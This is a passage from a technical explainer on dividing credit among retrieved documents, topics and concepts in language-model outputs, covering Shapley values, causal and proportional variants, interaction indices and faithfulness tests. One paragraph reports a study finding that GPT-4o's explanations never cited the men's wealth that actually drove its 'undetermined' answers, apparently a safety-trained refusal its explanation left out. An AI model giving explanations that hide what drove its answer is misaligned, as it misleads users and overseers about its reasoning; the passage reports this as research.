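In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches for relevant documents and puts them in the model's prompt. These documents often contain some of the same information. Nematov, Kalai and colleagues (2025) divided credit among ten documents at a time in *Source Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. They defined v(S) as the log probability that the model would produce its original answer word for word if given only the documents in S.

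The first experiment used real questions. For each one, the target was the group of k documents whose joint removal lowered this score most. With Mistral-7B and groups of three, the three documents with the highest Shapley values included 77% of that group on average, against 57% for the top three by leave-one-out. For groups of five, the figures were 78% and 61%, where random choice would give 50%. Leave-one-out did little better than chance on these larger groups, probably because many of the documents could replace one another.

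Nematov and colleagues then wrote 20 sets of documents for each of three relationships, about invented places so that the model couldn't know the answers. Redundant documents each contain the answer. Complementary ones each contain half of it, and synergistic ones are useful only together, as when one document names a capital city and another gives that city's weather. The Shapley value can't distinguish ideal versions of the three:

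| Relationship | A alone | B alone | Both | Shapley values | Leave-one-out scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| Complementary | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Synergistic | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3, 3 | 6, 6 |

This is the same ambiguity as in the three loan models that agreed on every real application. Nematov and colleagues report that they couldn't tell duplicate documents from complementary ones by their scores, because in both kinds of pair one document scored high and the other slightly lower. *Document Attribution in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), their slides on the work, suggests measuring interactions between documents.

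But their complementary example may be a poor one. They asked which two functions a magic loom performs, and the printed answer was only that it "performs two functions". The model could have taken that from the question without using either document.

In the real tests, unlike the ideal table, the paired documents didn't score equally. When two documents duplicated each other, the one that came first in the prompt got more credit, and swapping them swapped the scores. Nematov and colleagues call this a position bias. But the Shapley formula implies that

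φ_A − φ_B = weighted average of [ v(S with A) − v(S with B) ]

where S ranges over the coalitions that contain neither document. Coalitions that contain both cancel out. A and B also occupied the first two places in the prompt, so whichever one remained was always first. The gap therefore can't come from the model paying more attention to an earlier copy while it scores the coalitions.

The first document's extra credit probably comes from the answer being explained. In one example, documents A and B both describe a greeting in the invented town of Blimpton. When A came first, the model answered in A's words, "touching elbows while saying". When B came first, it copied B's phrase, "the elbow-touch greeting". Since v(S) measures the probability of those exact words, the two documents are redundant for the fact but not for the wording. Giving more credit to the first document seems correct,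 because the model apparently copied it.

A similar explanation fits the synergistic documents. One document names Lyra Vael as a planet's most popular actor, and another gives her salary. Nematov and colleagues asked for the salary of the most popular actor and expected both documents to get high scores, but every method scored the one with the salary higher. Across the 20 sets and three models, the document with the direct answer usually got much more credit. It contains most of the words in the answer, so it makes that answer more likely by itself. If neither document had been useful without the other, their Shapley values would have been equal.

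The Shapley axioms still hold in this setting. Nematov and colleagues say they are violated because two documents' joint score isn't the sum of their separate scores, but the additivity axiom concerns the sum of two value functions, not the sum of two documents' scores.

### When the model already knows the answer

A fact in the prompt can also duplicate something the model learned in training, and an analyst can't delete that copy. Suppose two passages and the model's memory each supply the same answer, worth 6 points. If the analyst could remove each source independently, Shapley values would give each one 2 points. Since memory is always present, the empty prompt already scores 6 points, so both passages get zero.

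Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, created this situation deliberately. They fine-tuned three open-weight models on cybersecurity documents, training them further so that they would learn the contents. Each prompt contained a multiple-choice question and six passages, three from those documents and three from documents the models had not trained on. Four attribution methods ranked the passages for each model before and after fine-tuning.

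The agreement between the two rankings was 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical. With these settings, two random rankings of six passages would score about 0.33 on average, so some of the methods were barely more consistent than chance. This change seems too large for the new knowledge alone to explain. Repeating the test after fine-tuning on unrelated documents would show how much the rankings shift without the new knowledge.

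Three of the methods measure changes in the answer's log probability, and their scores generally fell after fine-tuning, as one would expect. The fourth, TokenShapley, uses the model's internal representations, and its scores changed only slightly.

Trinh and colleagues treat the changed rankings as a failure, because a passage that supports the answer does so whether or not the model already knows what the passage says. They distinguish the contribution of a passage's text from that of the knowledge it carries. But if an attribution is meant to match what the output depends on, lower scores are correct, because the fine-tuned model can answer without the passage and so depends less on its text.

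The methods were also adapted to label each passage as new information or as something the model had learned. The best was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the correct labels are based on which documents a passage came from, not on which source the model used. Passages from the fine-tuning documents are also in the prompt, so the model may well have read the answer there.

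In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) tested whether a model's answers came from its prompt or its memory by making the two disagree. They took questions that a model had answered with the help of retrieved passages and changed a fact, usually a date, throughout those passages. They concluded that the model had relied on the prompt if it then gave the false version, and on memory if it gave the true one. They attributed 1.2% to 15.7% of the decided cases to memory, depending on the model. In the four largest of the six models, at least 89% of the answers attributed to memory still cited a passage.

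This test measures which source the model follows when its memory and the passage conflict, which may differ from the source it used when they agreed. Qwen2.5-14B followed its memory 8.5% of the time when the false date was 2 to 5 years off, and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years off. The size of the later change can't affect where the original answer came from, so the rate must partly reflect how believable the false date was. In about a quarter of cases, the model reported the passage's date but also gave the true one and objected that the source looked wrong.

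Abbas and colleagues used their labels to test ten attribution methods. A method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen answer from memory as more memory-based than a randomly chosen answer from the prompt, so guessing would score 0.5. Leave-one-out scored between 0.54 and 0.67. Comparing the probability of the disputed word with and without all the passages did better, averaging 0.79. Abbas and colleagues conclude that even this comparison measures what the model knew rather than what it used to answer.

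### What "uses" can mean

Suppose the loan application states the applicant's income in two sentences, and either one is enough for the model to give her the same score. The question "Does the model use this sentence?" then has at least four meanings:

| Meaning of "uses" | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The score requires this sentence | Delete it and keep the other | False of both sentences |
| This sentence is enough for the score | Keep it and delete the other | True of both sentences |
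| The score requires the fact | Delete both sentences | True, unless the model can infer or recall the income |
| The model took the fact from this sentence | Trace the computation inside the model | Deletion can't settle it |

Yuan and colleagues similarly distinguish between hiding one copy of a fact, which tests whether that copy is necessary, and hiding every copy, which tests whether the answer depends on the fact. Neither test identifies which copy the model used.

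With only two sentences A and B, the Shapley value averages the first two tests:

φ_A = ½ [ v(A) − v(∅) ] + ½ [ v(A and B) − v(B) ]

The first bracket measures how many points the sentence adds by itself, and the second how many points the model loses without it. For two copies that are worth 6 points either alone or together, these are 6 and 0, which average to 3. Each copy would get this value whether the model used only the first sentence, only the second, or both, so a value of 3 doesn't show that the model took half of its information from each.

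A language model processes the whole prompt and can combine information from both sentences, so it may not have relied on just one. Sometimes the output contains a clue about the source, as when the model copied one document's description of the Blimpton greeting, but a repayment score of 60% contains none. The analyst could change one sentence to $82,000 and the other to $85,000 and see which figure the model uses, but the model might treat conflicting sentences differently from sentences that agree.

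If deleting both sentences changes the score, the bank can tell the applicant that the score depended on her stated income and that either sentence would have been enough.

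## Can another way of dividing credit repair the problem?

The Shapley value splits the credit for redundant topics because it weights every order of arrival equally. Some researchers have proposed weighting the orders differently or changing the value function, while others report the overlap as a separate number. The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four axioms, so any rule that computes different numbers from the same scores, still one per topic, must break at least one axiom.

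### Putting causes before effects

Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, give up symmetry. They argue that if one feature causes another and completely determines it, we may want to credit the cause with everything instead of splitting the credit equally. Their rule is

φᵢ = Σ w(π) × [marginal contribution of i in order π]

where the weights w(π) add up to 1 over all orders π. The other three axioms hold whatever the weights are. In their main version, an order gets zero weight if it puts an effect before its known cause, and the remaining orders share the weight equally. They use the conditional value function throughout.

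The bank's model 6x₁ uses only income. When the two ratings have a correlation of 0.8 and an applicant scores 1 on both, the ordinary conditional Shapley value gives employment 2.4 points and income 3.6. If good jobs cause good incomes, the causal order always puts employment first, so employment gets 4.8 points and income gets 1.2. This doubles the credit of a topic that the model doesn't use. If incomes cause jobs, income gets all 6 points, which matches what the model uses, but only by luck.

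So asymmetric values don't help the applicant who wants to know what the output depends on, but they can help trace predictions back to root causes. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000, and put age, sex, race and native country before the eight other features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3% of the model's accuracy, because it helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours. The asymmetric value measures how much of the accuracy is available from sex alone, not how the prediction would change if a clerk changed the recorded sex.

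The method is also sensitive to causal assumptions that should not affect the result. *Causal Shapley Values* gives the example of a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent binary features is 1. When the output is 1, each feature has a Shapley value of 1/4. If the analyst then assumes that the first feature precedes the second, with a causal link of zero strength, the asymmetric values become 0 and 1/2, even though the data and the model have not changed.

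### Intervening in a causal graph

*Causal Shapley Values* keeps the equal weights and changes the value function instead:

v(S) = E[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The "do" comes from Judea Pearl's theory of causation. It means that someone sets the features in S from outside, which changes whatever those features cause but not what causes them. The resulting scores satisfy all four axioms. The table gives employment's credit for the same applicant and model, and income gets the rest of the 6 points.

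| How the two topics are related | Conditional | Asymmetric | Causal | Interventional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs cause incomes | 2.4 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Incomes cause jobs | 2.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Education causes both | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Each causes the other | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

Only the causal version distinguishes a common cause from mutual influence, but it still gives employment 40% of the credit in two of the four rows.

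The paper also provides a useful way to split each value into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the output when the topic's actual content replaces its average content and the other missing topics keep the distribution they had. The indirect part comes from the change in that distribution. A topic that the model doesn't read always has a direct part of zero, so employment's 2.4 points would all appear as indirect credit, and the applicant could see that the model hadn't used her employment section. But income's direct part would be only 3.6, even though the model gets all 6 points from income, because the direct part of a topic that the model does read still depends on correlation.

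Indirect credit can make sense for other purposes. In a bike rental dataset from Washington, a model predicted similar demand for an October day and a December day, both about 13°C. Interventional values gave nearly the same explanation for both days. The causal values also credited the season, since 13°C is cool for October and mild for December.

### Where would a causal order among topics come from?

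Neither method needs a complete causal graph. Asymmetric values can use any partial order, such as age before education. Causal values also require the analyst to say, for each group of features she can't order, whether a hidden common cause explains their correlation. Users of the software package described in *shapr* (2025) provide the same information.

With prose, it isn't clear which causal process the order should describe. It could describe the applicant's circumstances, where a nurse's job determines her salary. It could also describe how she wrote the application. If she wants to look reliable, she chooses what to say about both her job and her salary, so her motive is a common cause of the two sections. A third option is the model's processing. In most language models, earlier text can affect how the model processes later text but not the reverse, so this order depends only on the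 application's layout. According to the table, switching from the first account to the second would cut employment's causal value from 2.4 to 0.

Stock analysts' reports are no easier. Strong sales may lead an analyst to raise a target price, but an analyst who already likes the stock may also describe the sales more warmly. Medical records seem more promising, because a patient's age precedes a diagnosis and the diagnosis usually precedes the treatment. But a doctor may still write the whole note after forming an opinion.

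The "do" calculation also needs someone to produce its text. If jobs cause incomes, the score for employment alone needs income sections that suit the stated job, but the score for income alone needs employment sections drawn from all applicants. A language model that fills the gaps can guess either section from the other just as easily, so the analyst would have to recognize the second case herself and hide the income section from the model.

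### Credit in proportion to what a topic adds

Statisticians who divide explained variance among predictors have long wanted a variable with a regression coefficient of zero to get no credit. Feldman proposed a rule for linear regression that achieves this, and Herin, Il Idrissi and colleagues (2022), in *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis*, extended it to other models. Their value function v(S) is the share of the variation in a model's output that the inputs in S can explain. For a set of topics A, define the loss from removing it:

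L(A) = v(all topics) − v(all topics except A)

The rule removes topics one at a time and averages the losses over all orders, like the Shapley value, but the orders have unequal weights. An order's weight is proportional to 1 divided by the product of the losses after each removal, so orders that remove the least useful topics first count for more. With two topics this reduces to a simple formula:

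credit for income = v(both) × L(income) / [ L(income) + L(employment) ]

The two topics share the total in proportion to their leave-one-out scores. For the model 6x₁ at a correlation of 0.8, income explains all the variation in the output and employment alone explains 64%. Removing income therefore lowers the explained variation by 36 percentage points and removing employment doesn't change it, so income gets 100% of the credit and employment gets 0%. The Shapley shares are 68% and 32%. Herin and colleagues prove that a variable the model doesn't need always gets zero, no matter how strongly it correlates with the others, as long as no variable is an exact function of the rest.

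The rule loses additivity because its weights depend on the value function. It instead preserves ratios between credits. For any two topics in a group, the ratio stays the same when we recalculate each topic's credit without the other.

The proviso about exact functions matters a great deal for repeated text. When the correlation reaches 1, removing either topic alone loses nothing, and the simple formula becomes zero divided by zero. Herin and colleagues extend the rule to such cases, giving each duplicate half of the pair's credit. Employment's credit for the model 6x₁ is therefore 0% at a correlation of 0.999 and 50% at exactly 1. The pair still keeps its joint credit. If two identical topics together explain 10 points and a third topic adds 0.1 of its own, the rule gives them 5, 5 and 0.1, whereas RISE would give all the credit to the third.

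When two topics are near-duplicates, the rule divides one small number by another, so small estimation errors can distort the split. For the model 3x₁ + 3x₂ at a correlation of 0.99, removing either topic loses only 0.5% of the variation. The correct split is equal, but if the analyst estimates one loss as 0.25% and the other as 0.75%, she will report 25% and 75%.

The proportional rule also requires that adding a topic never lower the score, which rules out the loan officer's bar chart because the debts section lowers it. Lv's stock portfolios break the requirement too, since adding topics to the strategic outlook text made them perform worse. Proportional rules are therefore best suited to shares of variance in a model with reliable estimates and no exact copies, and a language model prompt often meets none of these three conditions.

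### Reporting joint effects separately

An interaction index drops the requirement of one number per topic. For two topics, the joint term is the same as the dividend from the proof of the Shapley formula:

interaction = v(both) − v(income) − v(employment) + v(neither)

The calculation below uses the three loan models that agree on every real application when the ratings always match. The applicant scores 1 on both topics, and the reference input is 0, so v(neither) is 0 for each model.

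| Model | Income only | Employment only | Both | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6x₁ | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 − 6 − 0 + 0 = 0 | 6, 0 |
| 3x₁ + 3x₂ | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0 | 3, 3 |
| 6 max(x₁, x₂) | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 − 6 − 6 + 0 = −6 | 3, 3 |

The interaction distinguishes the last two models. An applicant who sees "income 6, employment 6, overlap −6" can work out that losing one topic doesn't change the score, but losing both lowers it by 6 points.

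The reference input makes this possible. With the conditional value function, every coalition except the empty one scores 6, so the interaction is −6 for all three models. That value would show that the topics carry the same information in the data, but not how the model combines them. Interaction indices need no causal knowledge, but they still require choosing v.

With three or more topics there is a choice about where to stop. Ten topics have 45 pairs and 120 triples, and an analyst who reports only pairs has to put the larger joint effects somewhere. The usual axioms no longer settle how. *Faith-Shap* (2022) adds the requirement that the reported terms, added up for each coalition, come as close as possible to v(S). Closeness means weighted squared error, where a coalition of s out of d topics has a weight proportional to

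(d − 1) / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

Here C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size, and the terms must match the scores for the empty and full coalitions exactly. Only one index meets this requirement and also satisfies versions of the four axioms for interactions. If the analyst allows only single topics, this index is the ordinary Shapley value, so the Shapley value is the best purely additive summary of v by this measure.

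Applied to the original loan table, the method gives these numbers:

| Topic or pair | Single topics only (Shapley) | Up to pairs (Faith-Shap) |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.132 | 0.207 |
| Employment | 0.107 | 0.187 |
| Debts | −0.138 | −0.143 |
| Income and employment | | −0.160 |
| Income and debts | | 0.010 |
| Employment and debts | | 0.000 |

Adding up the Shapley values gives scores that are off by as much as 0.087 for some coalitions. With the six numbers on the right, the error is at most 0.007. They predict that removing employment alone lowers the repayment score by 0.027 (the true figure is 0.02) and that removing income and employment together lowers it by 0.243 (the true figure is 0.25). For three topics, the three extra numbers improve accuracy a lot, but they also require the loan officer to explain what a negative overlap is.

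### Interactions in long prompts

A long prompt can contain hundreds of sentences, but earlier methods for computing interaction indices handle only about 20 pieces of text. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) handles about 1,000 by assuming that only a few interactions matter and that each involves only a few pieces.

Their method writes the score of every coalition S as a sum of terms, one for each set T of pieces:

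v(S) = Σ F(T) × (−1)^(number of pieces in both S and T)

SPEX uses a kind of Fourier transform. It chooses which pieces of the input to mask so that the terms fall into groups whose totals it can calculate. If a group contains only one large term, changing the masks in a planned way flips that term's sign in a pattern that identifies its pieces. The pattern comes from an error-correcting code, the kind used to recover messages from noisy channels, so the search still works when the model's output is moderately noisy.

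In this form it is easy to see what the Shapley value leaves out:

φᵢ = −2 × Σ F(T) / |T|, summed over sets T that contain i and have an odd number of pieces

Terms for pairs of topics do not affect the Shapley value. The models 3x₁ + 3x₂ and 6 max(x₁, x₂) both have a term of −1.5 for each single topic, so they have the same Shapley values even though their pair terms are 0 and −1.5.

Kang and colleagues tested SPEX with small language models on film reviews and two sets of reading-comprehension questions. They measured how well each method's scores predicted the model's output under 10,000 random maskings of each input. On long inputs, SPEX was up to 20% better than methods that score pieces one at a time. In one 128-sentence input, the most important three-way interaction was among exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.

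SPEX also produced a more informative explanation of a mistake by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The model was given a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the people on the track, and it answered wrongly 92% of the time. SHAP attributed the mistake mostly to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. This is plausible, but one example isn't enough to establish it.

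The evidence has limits for studying redundancy. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human annotations are a flat set of words, while SPEX's output describes logical combinations, and that the tests cover only a handful of datasets. An annotator who marks three sentences hasn't said whether the model needs all of them or just any one of them. The random maskings also keep only about half the text, so for 128 sentences they almost never come close to the complete prompt. Predicting the model's output well on these maskings doesn't guarantee a good prediction of what happens when someone deletes just one sentence. Kang and colleagues did run a separate test that removed the most influential pieces from the full input, and SPEX beat the single-piece methods on long inputs there too.

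The other obstacle is computation, since SPEX needs around 20,000 model calls for an input with 100 pieces. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced this about tenfold. It uses the fact that important interactions are usually hierarchical, meaning that when a set of pieces has a large term, the sets made by dropping one piece usually have large terms too. This held for over 80% of such smaller sets in the two tasks examined. ProxySPEX masks random pieces, fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs, and extracts the interactions from the trees. About 200 terms were enough to match the accuracy of the full set of terms.

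On average across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted masked outputs about 15% to 25% better than a linear model with one coefficient per piece. Butler and colleagues also note that ordinary SHAP values had done worse on this kind of test than always guessing the average output. This result counts less against SHAP than it seems to, because the Shapley value gives most weight to very small and very large coalitions, and random maskings contain almost none of either.

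Redundancy between two topics fits the hierarchical pattern, because each topic has a large effect alone and their interaction is large and negative. ProxySPEX should therefore be good at finding it. Interactions without smaller components are harder to find, and in simulations the trees did poorly when the important interactions weren't hierarchical. The papers on both methods also say that people find interactions hard to read.

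### A model whose contributions add up exactly

All these methods try to summarise a model that nobody designed to be easy to summarise. By contrast, the developers of Steerling-8B, the 8-billion-parameter language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, built the sum over concepts described earlier into its final calculation. A module between the main network and the output layer rebuilds the model's internal representation from three parts:

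representation = Σ kᵢKᵢ + Σ uⱼUⱼ + ε

Each named concept i has an activation kᵢ between 0 and 1 and a learned direction Kᵢ. The uⱼ and Uⱼ are the same quantities for unnamed concepts, which the model learns without labels, and ε is the remainder. The model has more than 33,000 named concepts and about three times as many unnamed ones. Because the output layer is linear, named concept i adds exactly kᵢ × (Kᵢ · W_y) to the logit of token y, where W_y is the output layer's direction for that token. For example, if "income" has an activation of 0.5 and the dot product of its direction with the direction for "Yes" is 4, it adds 2 to the logit of "Yes".

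Setting that activation to zero and leaving the others fixed would lower the logit by exactly 2. Because the logit is a plain sum, the order in which we remove the concepts doesn't matter, so each concept's leave-one-out score would equal its Shapley value. This solves the problem of dividing credit, but only for interventions on the concepts in the final step. If the applicant deletes her income section, the main network processes a different text, and many activations may change at once.

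To train the model to use the module, the team labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of text with concepts and penalised the model for missing them. On average benchmark scores, Steerling-8B came within about 10% of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute. The team's measure of how much of the prediction goes through concepts was 0.876, where 1 means nothing goes through the remainder. But this figure counts unnamed concepts as well as named ones, so it doesn't mean that concepts a person can recognise explain 88% of an answer.

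Deliberately changing a concept is a more direct test. After the main training run, researchers added the directions of 72 concepts to the model's internal representation and had a language model grade the resulting text from 0 to 2.

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 |
| Adding the concept's direction | 1.072 | 0.972 |

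The directions clearly affect what the model writes, but they also make the writing worse, and about a third of the concepts did not become active at any strength. The team blamed the lack of such interventions in training and added a steering phase to the next stage. Whatever the cause, the test intervenes earlier in the network than the exact sum does, so it shows that the sum's guarantee doesn't extend to the rest of the model.

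### When learned concepts overlap

Correlation becomes a problem again when two concepts nearly always occur together. Suppose "income" and "employment" both have an activation of 1 in every loan application. Their directions could add 6 and 0 to the logit of "Yes", or 3 and 3, and the model's predictions would be identical. The training labels don't determine which split the model learns, because they only record which concepts appear somewhere in a passage. Either split would accurately describe how the model that learned it computes the logit, but another training run might produce a different one.

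The training procedure penalizes overlap only between the named concepts as a group and the unnamed concepts as a group, so it does not keep "income" separate from "employment". The penalty also detects only linear relationships. Even this limited separation weakened in the last third of the main training run, when the measure of overlap rose sharply to about 2.7. After further training, the measure was 1.55.

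A concept can also carry information that isn't reflected in its name. The paper calls this leakage and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. The concept's number would still be correct, since removing the concept would change the output by that amount, but a reader would misunderstand what had been removed. In the loan example, the "employment" concept might carry information about salary. The applicant could then learn that employment added 3 points and rewrite her job description, even though the sentence about her pay was the one that mattered.

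## How can a topic attribution be checked against what the model uses?

An analyst can check an attribution by using it to predict how the output will respond to a change in the input, then making that change and rerunning the model. The result depends on which change she chooses, especially when topics overlap.

### Deleting the top-ranked topics

The most common tests delete text. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give standard definitions of two of them. Write s for the model's score for the answer it gave, and R for the topics that an attribution ranks highest:

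comprehensiveness = s(full text) − s(text without R)

sufficiency = s(full text) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness means the answer depends on R. Low sufficiency is the good result, despite the name, because it means R is enough to support the answer.

Redundancy can make a correct ranking fail these tests. Suppose income and employment are fully redundant, so whichever is added first contributes 6 points and the other contributes nothing, while savings always contributes 2 points. The Shapley values are then 3 for income, 3 for employment and 2 for savings.

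| Topics in R | Points lost when R is absent | Points left when only R is present |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 0 | 6 |
| Savings | 2 | 2 |
| Income and employment | 6 | 6 |
| Income and savings | 2 | 8 |

If the analyst deletes one topic, a ranking that puts savings first scores better than the Shapley ranking, because the employment section makes up for the missing income section. If she deletes two, the Shapley ranking scores better. On the sufficiency test, the best pair of topics to keep is income and savings, which preserves all 8 points. A poor result can therefore come from repetition in the text rather than an error in the ranking. Deleting topics both singly and in pairs would reveal the repetition in this example.

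The shortened text may also be unlike anything in the model's training data. If deleting the income section lowers the score by 0.1, the test can't show whether the model used the income figure or responded to the application being incomplete. ROAR, one proposed remedy, retrains the model on data with the top-ranked features removed, so that such inputs are no longer unfamiliar. But the retrained model could learn to use employment in place of income even if the bank's model never did, and few auditors could retrain a large language model.

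Deletion tests have a further weakness when the attribution also came from deleting text. If the model guesses a nurse's income from her job whenever the income section is missing, that guess affects both the Shapley values and the test, so the two can agree even when the guess has distorted both.

### Rewriting one topic

Rewriting a topic leaves no gap in the text. Matton and colleagues, whose nursing example revealed an influence of gender that the model's explanations left out, developed a general method for this kind of test. GPT-4o lists the concepts in a question, then edits the question to change or remove one concept while keeping the rest the same. The model under test answers each version 50 times. A concept's effect is how much the distribution of answers differs before and after the edit, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence.

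They compared these effects with how often the model's own explanations cited each concept as a reason. The faithfulness score is the correlation between the two across the concepts in a question, averaged over questions. Fifty answers give a noisy estimate, so they used a statistical model that pools information across similar concepts.

| Model | Social bias questions | Medical exam questions |
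|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | 0.56 | 0.34 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.62 | 0.30 |

Each column is based on 30 questions, and the uncertainty is large. The 90% interval for GPT-4o on social bias runs from 0.24 to 0.86, so the ranking of the models could easily be wrong.

One question describes a rich man and a low-income man helping with a bake sale, and asks which of them is generally incompetent. GPT-4o's explanations always cited what the men were doing, which had an effect of 0.03, and never cited their wealth, which had an effect of 0.64. GPT-4o almost always answered "undetermined" when the question included the men's wealth, but frequently chose the man who was asking for help when that information was removed. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the model decline when a question mentions social identity, and that its explanations leave this out.

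These scores are for explanations that models write, but an analyst could use the same method on a topic attribution by replacing the citation rate with the size of each topic's Shapley value. The divergence is never negative, so she would have to check the signs of the Shapley values separately. Redundant topics would also make the check unreliable, because the method changes one concept at a time. In the example with Shapley values of 3, 3 and 2, neutralising each topic alone changes the score by 0, 0 and 2. The correlation between those two lists is −1, the worst possible result, even though the Shapley values are correct.

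Correlated topics mainly cause problems when the edit removes information. One medical question describes a 19-year-old patient who is "noted to be anorexic", refuses hospital meals and insists that she is fat. All three models cited the eating disorder in every explanation, yet removing the mention of anorexia had an effect of at most 0.04. Matton and colleagues suspect that the models could still infer the disorder from the other details, so the test underestimated its effect. They expect replacement to work better because the edited question gives a new value, so the model doesn't have to infer the missing one. They also propose editing correlated concepts together, but haven't tested this.

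Replacement can still create implausible combinations, and someone has to check the edits. In samples of 50, Matton and colleagues found errors in 6% of the edits to social bias questions and 10% of the edits to medical questions. One edit that should have changed only the races of two people also swapped their genders.

### When one topic causes another

Matton and colleagues try to hold every other concept fixed when they change one. In the real world, changing one thing often changes others, as when a new job brings a new salary. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built test data that include these knock-on effects.

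The researchers start with equations that specify which concepts influence which. In a dataset of interviews with nurses, for example, gender influences the nurse's licence and department, which in turn influence the risk of violence at work. GPT-4o writes each interview from the concept values, a template and some personal details. To change a concept, the researchers keep the template, personal details and every random term the same, recalculate all the concepts that the change affects, and have GPT-4o write the text again with its randomness turned off. In one case, changing a nurse from male to female also moved her from psychiatry to intensive care. The reference effect is the difference between the tested model's predictions for the two texts.

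The two approaches can disagree about the loan model 6x₁, which uses only income. Suppose jobs influence incomes, so that raising the employment rating by 1 raises the income rating by 0.8. The output then doesn't change if income is held fixed, as in Matton and colleagues' method, but rises by 4.8 if the effect on income is included. An applicant rewriting her job description needs the first number, while one thinking of changing jobs needs the second. An interventional Shapley attribution correctly gives employment zero for this model but would do badly on LIBERTy, so a low score there doesn't prove that an attribution is wrong about what the model uses.

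Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on five models, using three datasets: the nurse interviews, patients' descriptions of symptoms, and job applicants' personal statements. The only method based on Shapley values was ConceptSHAP, which divides a model's predictive performance among directions in its internal representation. The table shows the share of concept pairs that a method ranked in the right order, averaged over the three fine-tuned models on which the researchers ran ConceptSHAP. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

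| Method | Nurse interviews | Symptoms | Personal statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Matching | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

The matching method looks for similar texts in which the concept already has the new value, then compares the predictions for the original and matched texts. It uses a model fine-tuned on the same task to measure similarity. Because the matched texts come from the same equations as the original, their other concepts also tend to differ as those equations imply.

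ConceptSHAP did slightly worse than chance, which is a good reason not to use it for this purpose. The result is much weaker evidence about Shapley values for topics in the input, because ConceptSHAP never removes any text and measures a concept's contribution to accuracy, which isn't the same as the size of its effect on predictions.

The ranking measure also counts a mistake between two nearly equal effects the same as one between a large and a small effect. In the nurse interviews, the average effects on Llama-3.1-8B's predictions were between 0.21 and 0.23 for all seven concepts. Matching ordered only 57% of the pairs correctly for that model, but the order hardly matters when the effects are so similar.

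Edits made by a language model did badly on LIBERTy. In a test on individual texts, they ordered the effects correctly 49% of the time, against 74% for matching. Such edits had done best on CEBaB, an older benchmark of restaurant reviews edited by hand. Toker and colleagues think this is because people and language models both make minimal edits. That seems right, and it means CEBaB couldn't show whether the edits capture knock-on effects.

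An auditor can't easily build a test like LIBERTy for a real bank, because nobody has the equations that produced its applications. LIBERTy's texts are also synthetic, and human readers could find or infer 94% of the intended concept values on average, but only 85% in the personal statements. If a text doesn't convey a concept, a change to that concept may have no effect for reasons unrelated to the model.

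### Why reasonable tests disagree

Shanklin and colleagues argue that tests disagree because the meaning of an explanation is left unspecified. A list of two topics could mean that the answer depends on them, or that they are enough to support it. A list of numbers could be a forecast of how much the score will change, or only a ranking. They rewrote eight published criteria in a common form to show that each involves three choices: which altered inputs to use, which model response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They also prove that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a measure of forecasting error can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. In their view, better measurement won't remove this disagreement, because it isn't measurement error. Whoever runs the test has to justify the choices by what the explanation is for.

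Their main example is the notice that US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed calculating Shapley values against an approved reference applicant and naming the factors with the largest values. Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for notices of a fixed length k, this is the same as choosing the notice N with the highest value of

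correlation between [ s(x) − s(x with D replaced) ] and [ |N ∩ D| / k ]

Here s is the log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse for the applicant. D is a random set of factors changed to the reference applicant's values, drawn with weights from the Shapley formula, and |N ∩ D| is the number of factors in both N and D. A notice does well if s tends to fall further when more of the factors it names are changed. Naming the factors with the largest Shapley values is therefore best by this criterion, but the proof doesn't show that the criterion suits a refusal notice.

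In their example, an applicant's late payments raise the log-odds by 3, and her recent credit inquiries raise them by 2.5. A short credit history and heavy use of her credit limit together raise them by 4, but neither has any effect alone. The Shapley values are 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, so a notice listing two reasons would name late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting her credit use alone would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the named factors. If the figure for credit use was a mistake, the notice would give her no reason to check it.

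Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can be worked out for the same applicant:

| Reasons named | Sum of Shapley values | Fall when she corrects both | Rise from these two alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments, inquiries | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Late payments, short history | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| Short history, credit use | 4 | 4 | 4 |

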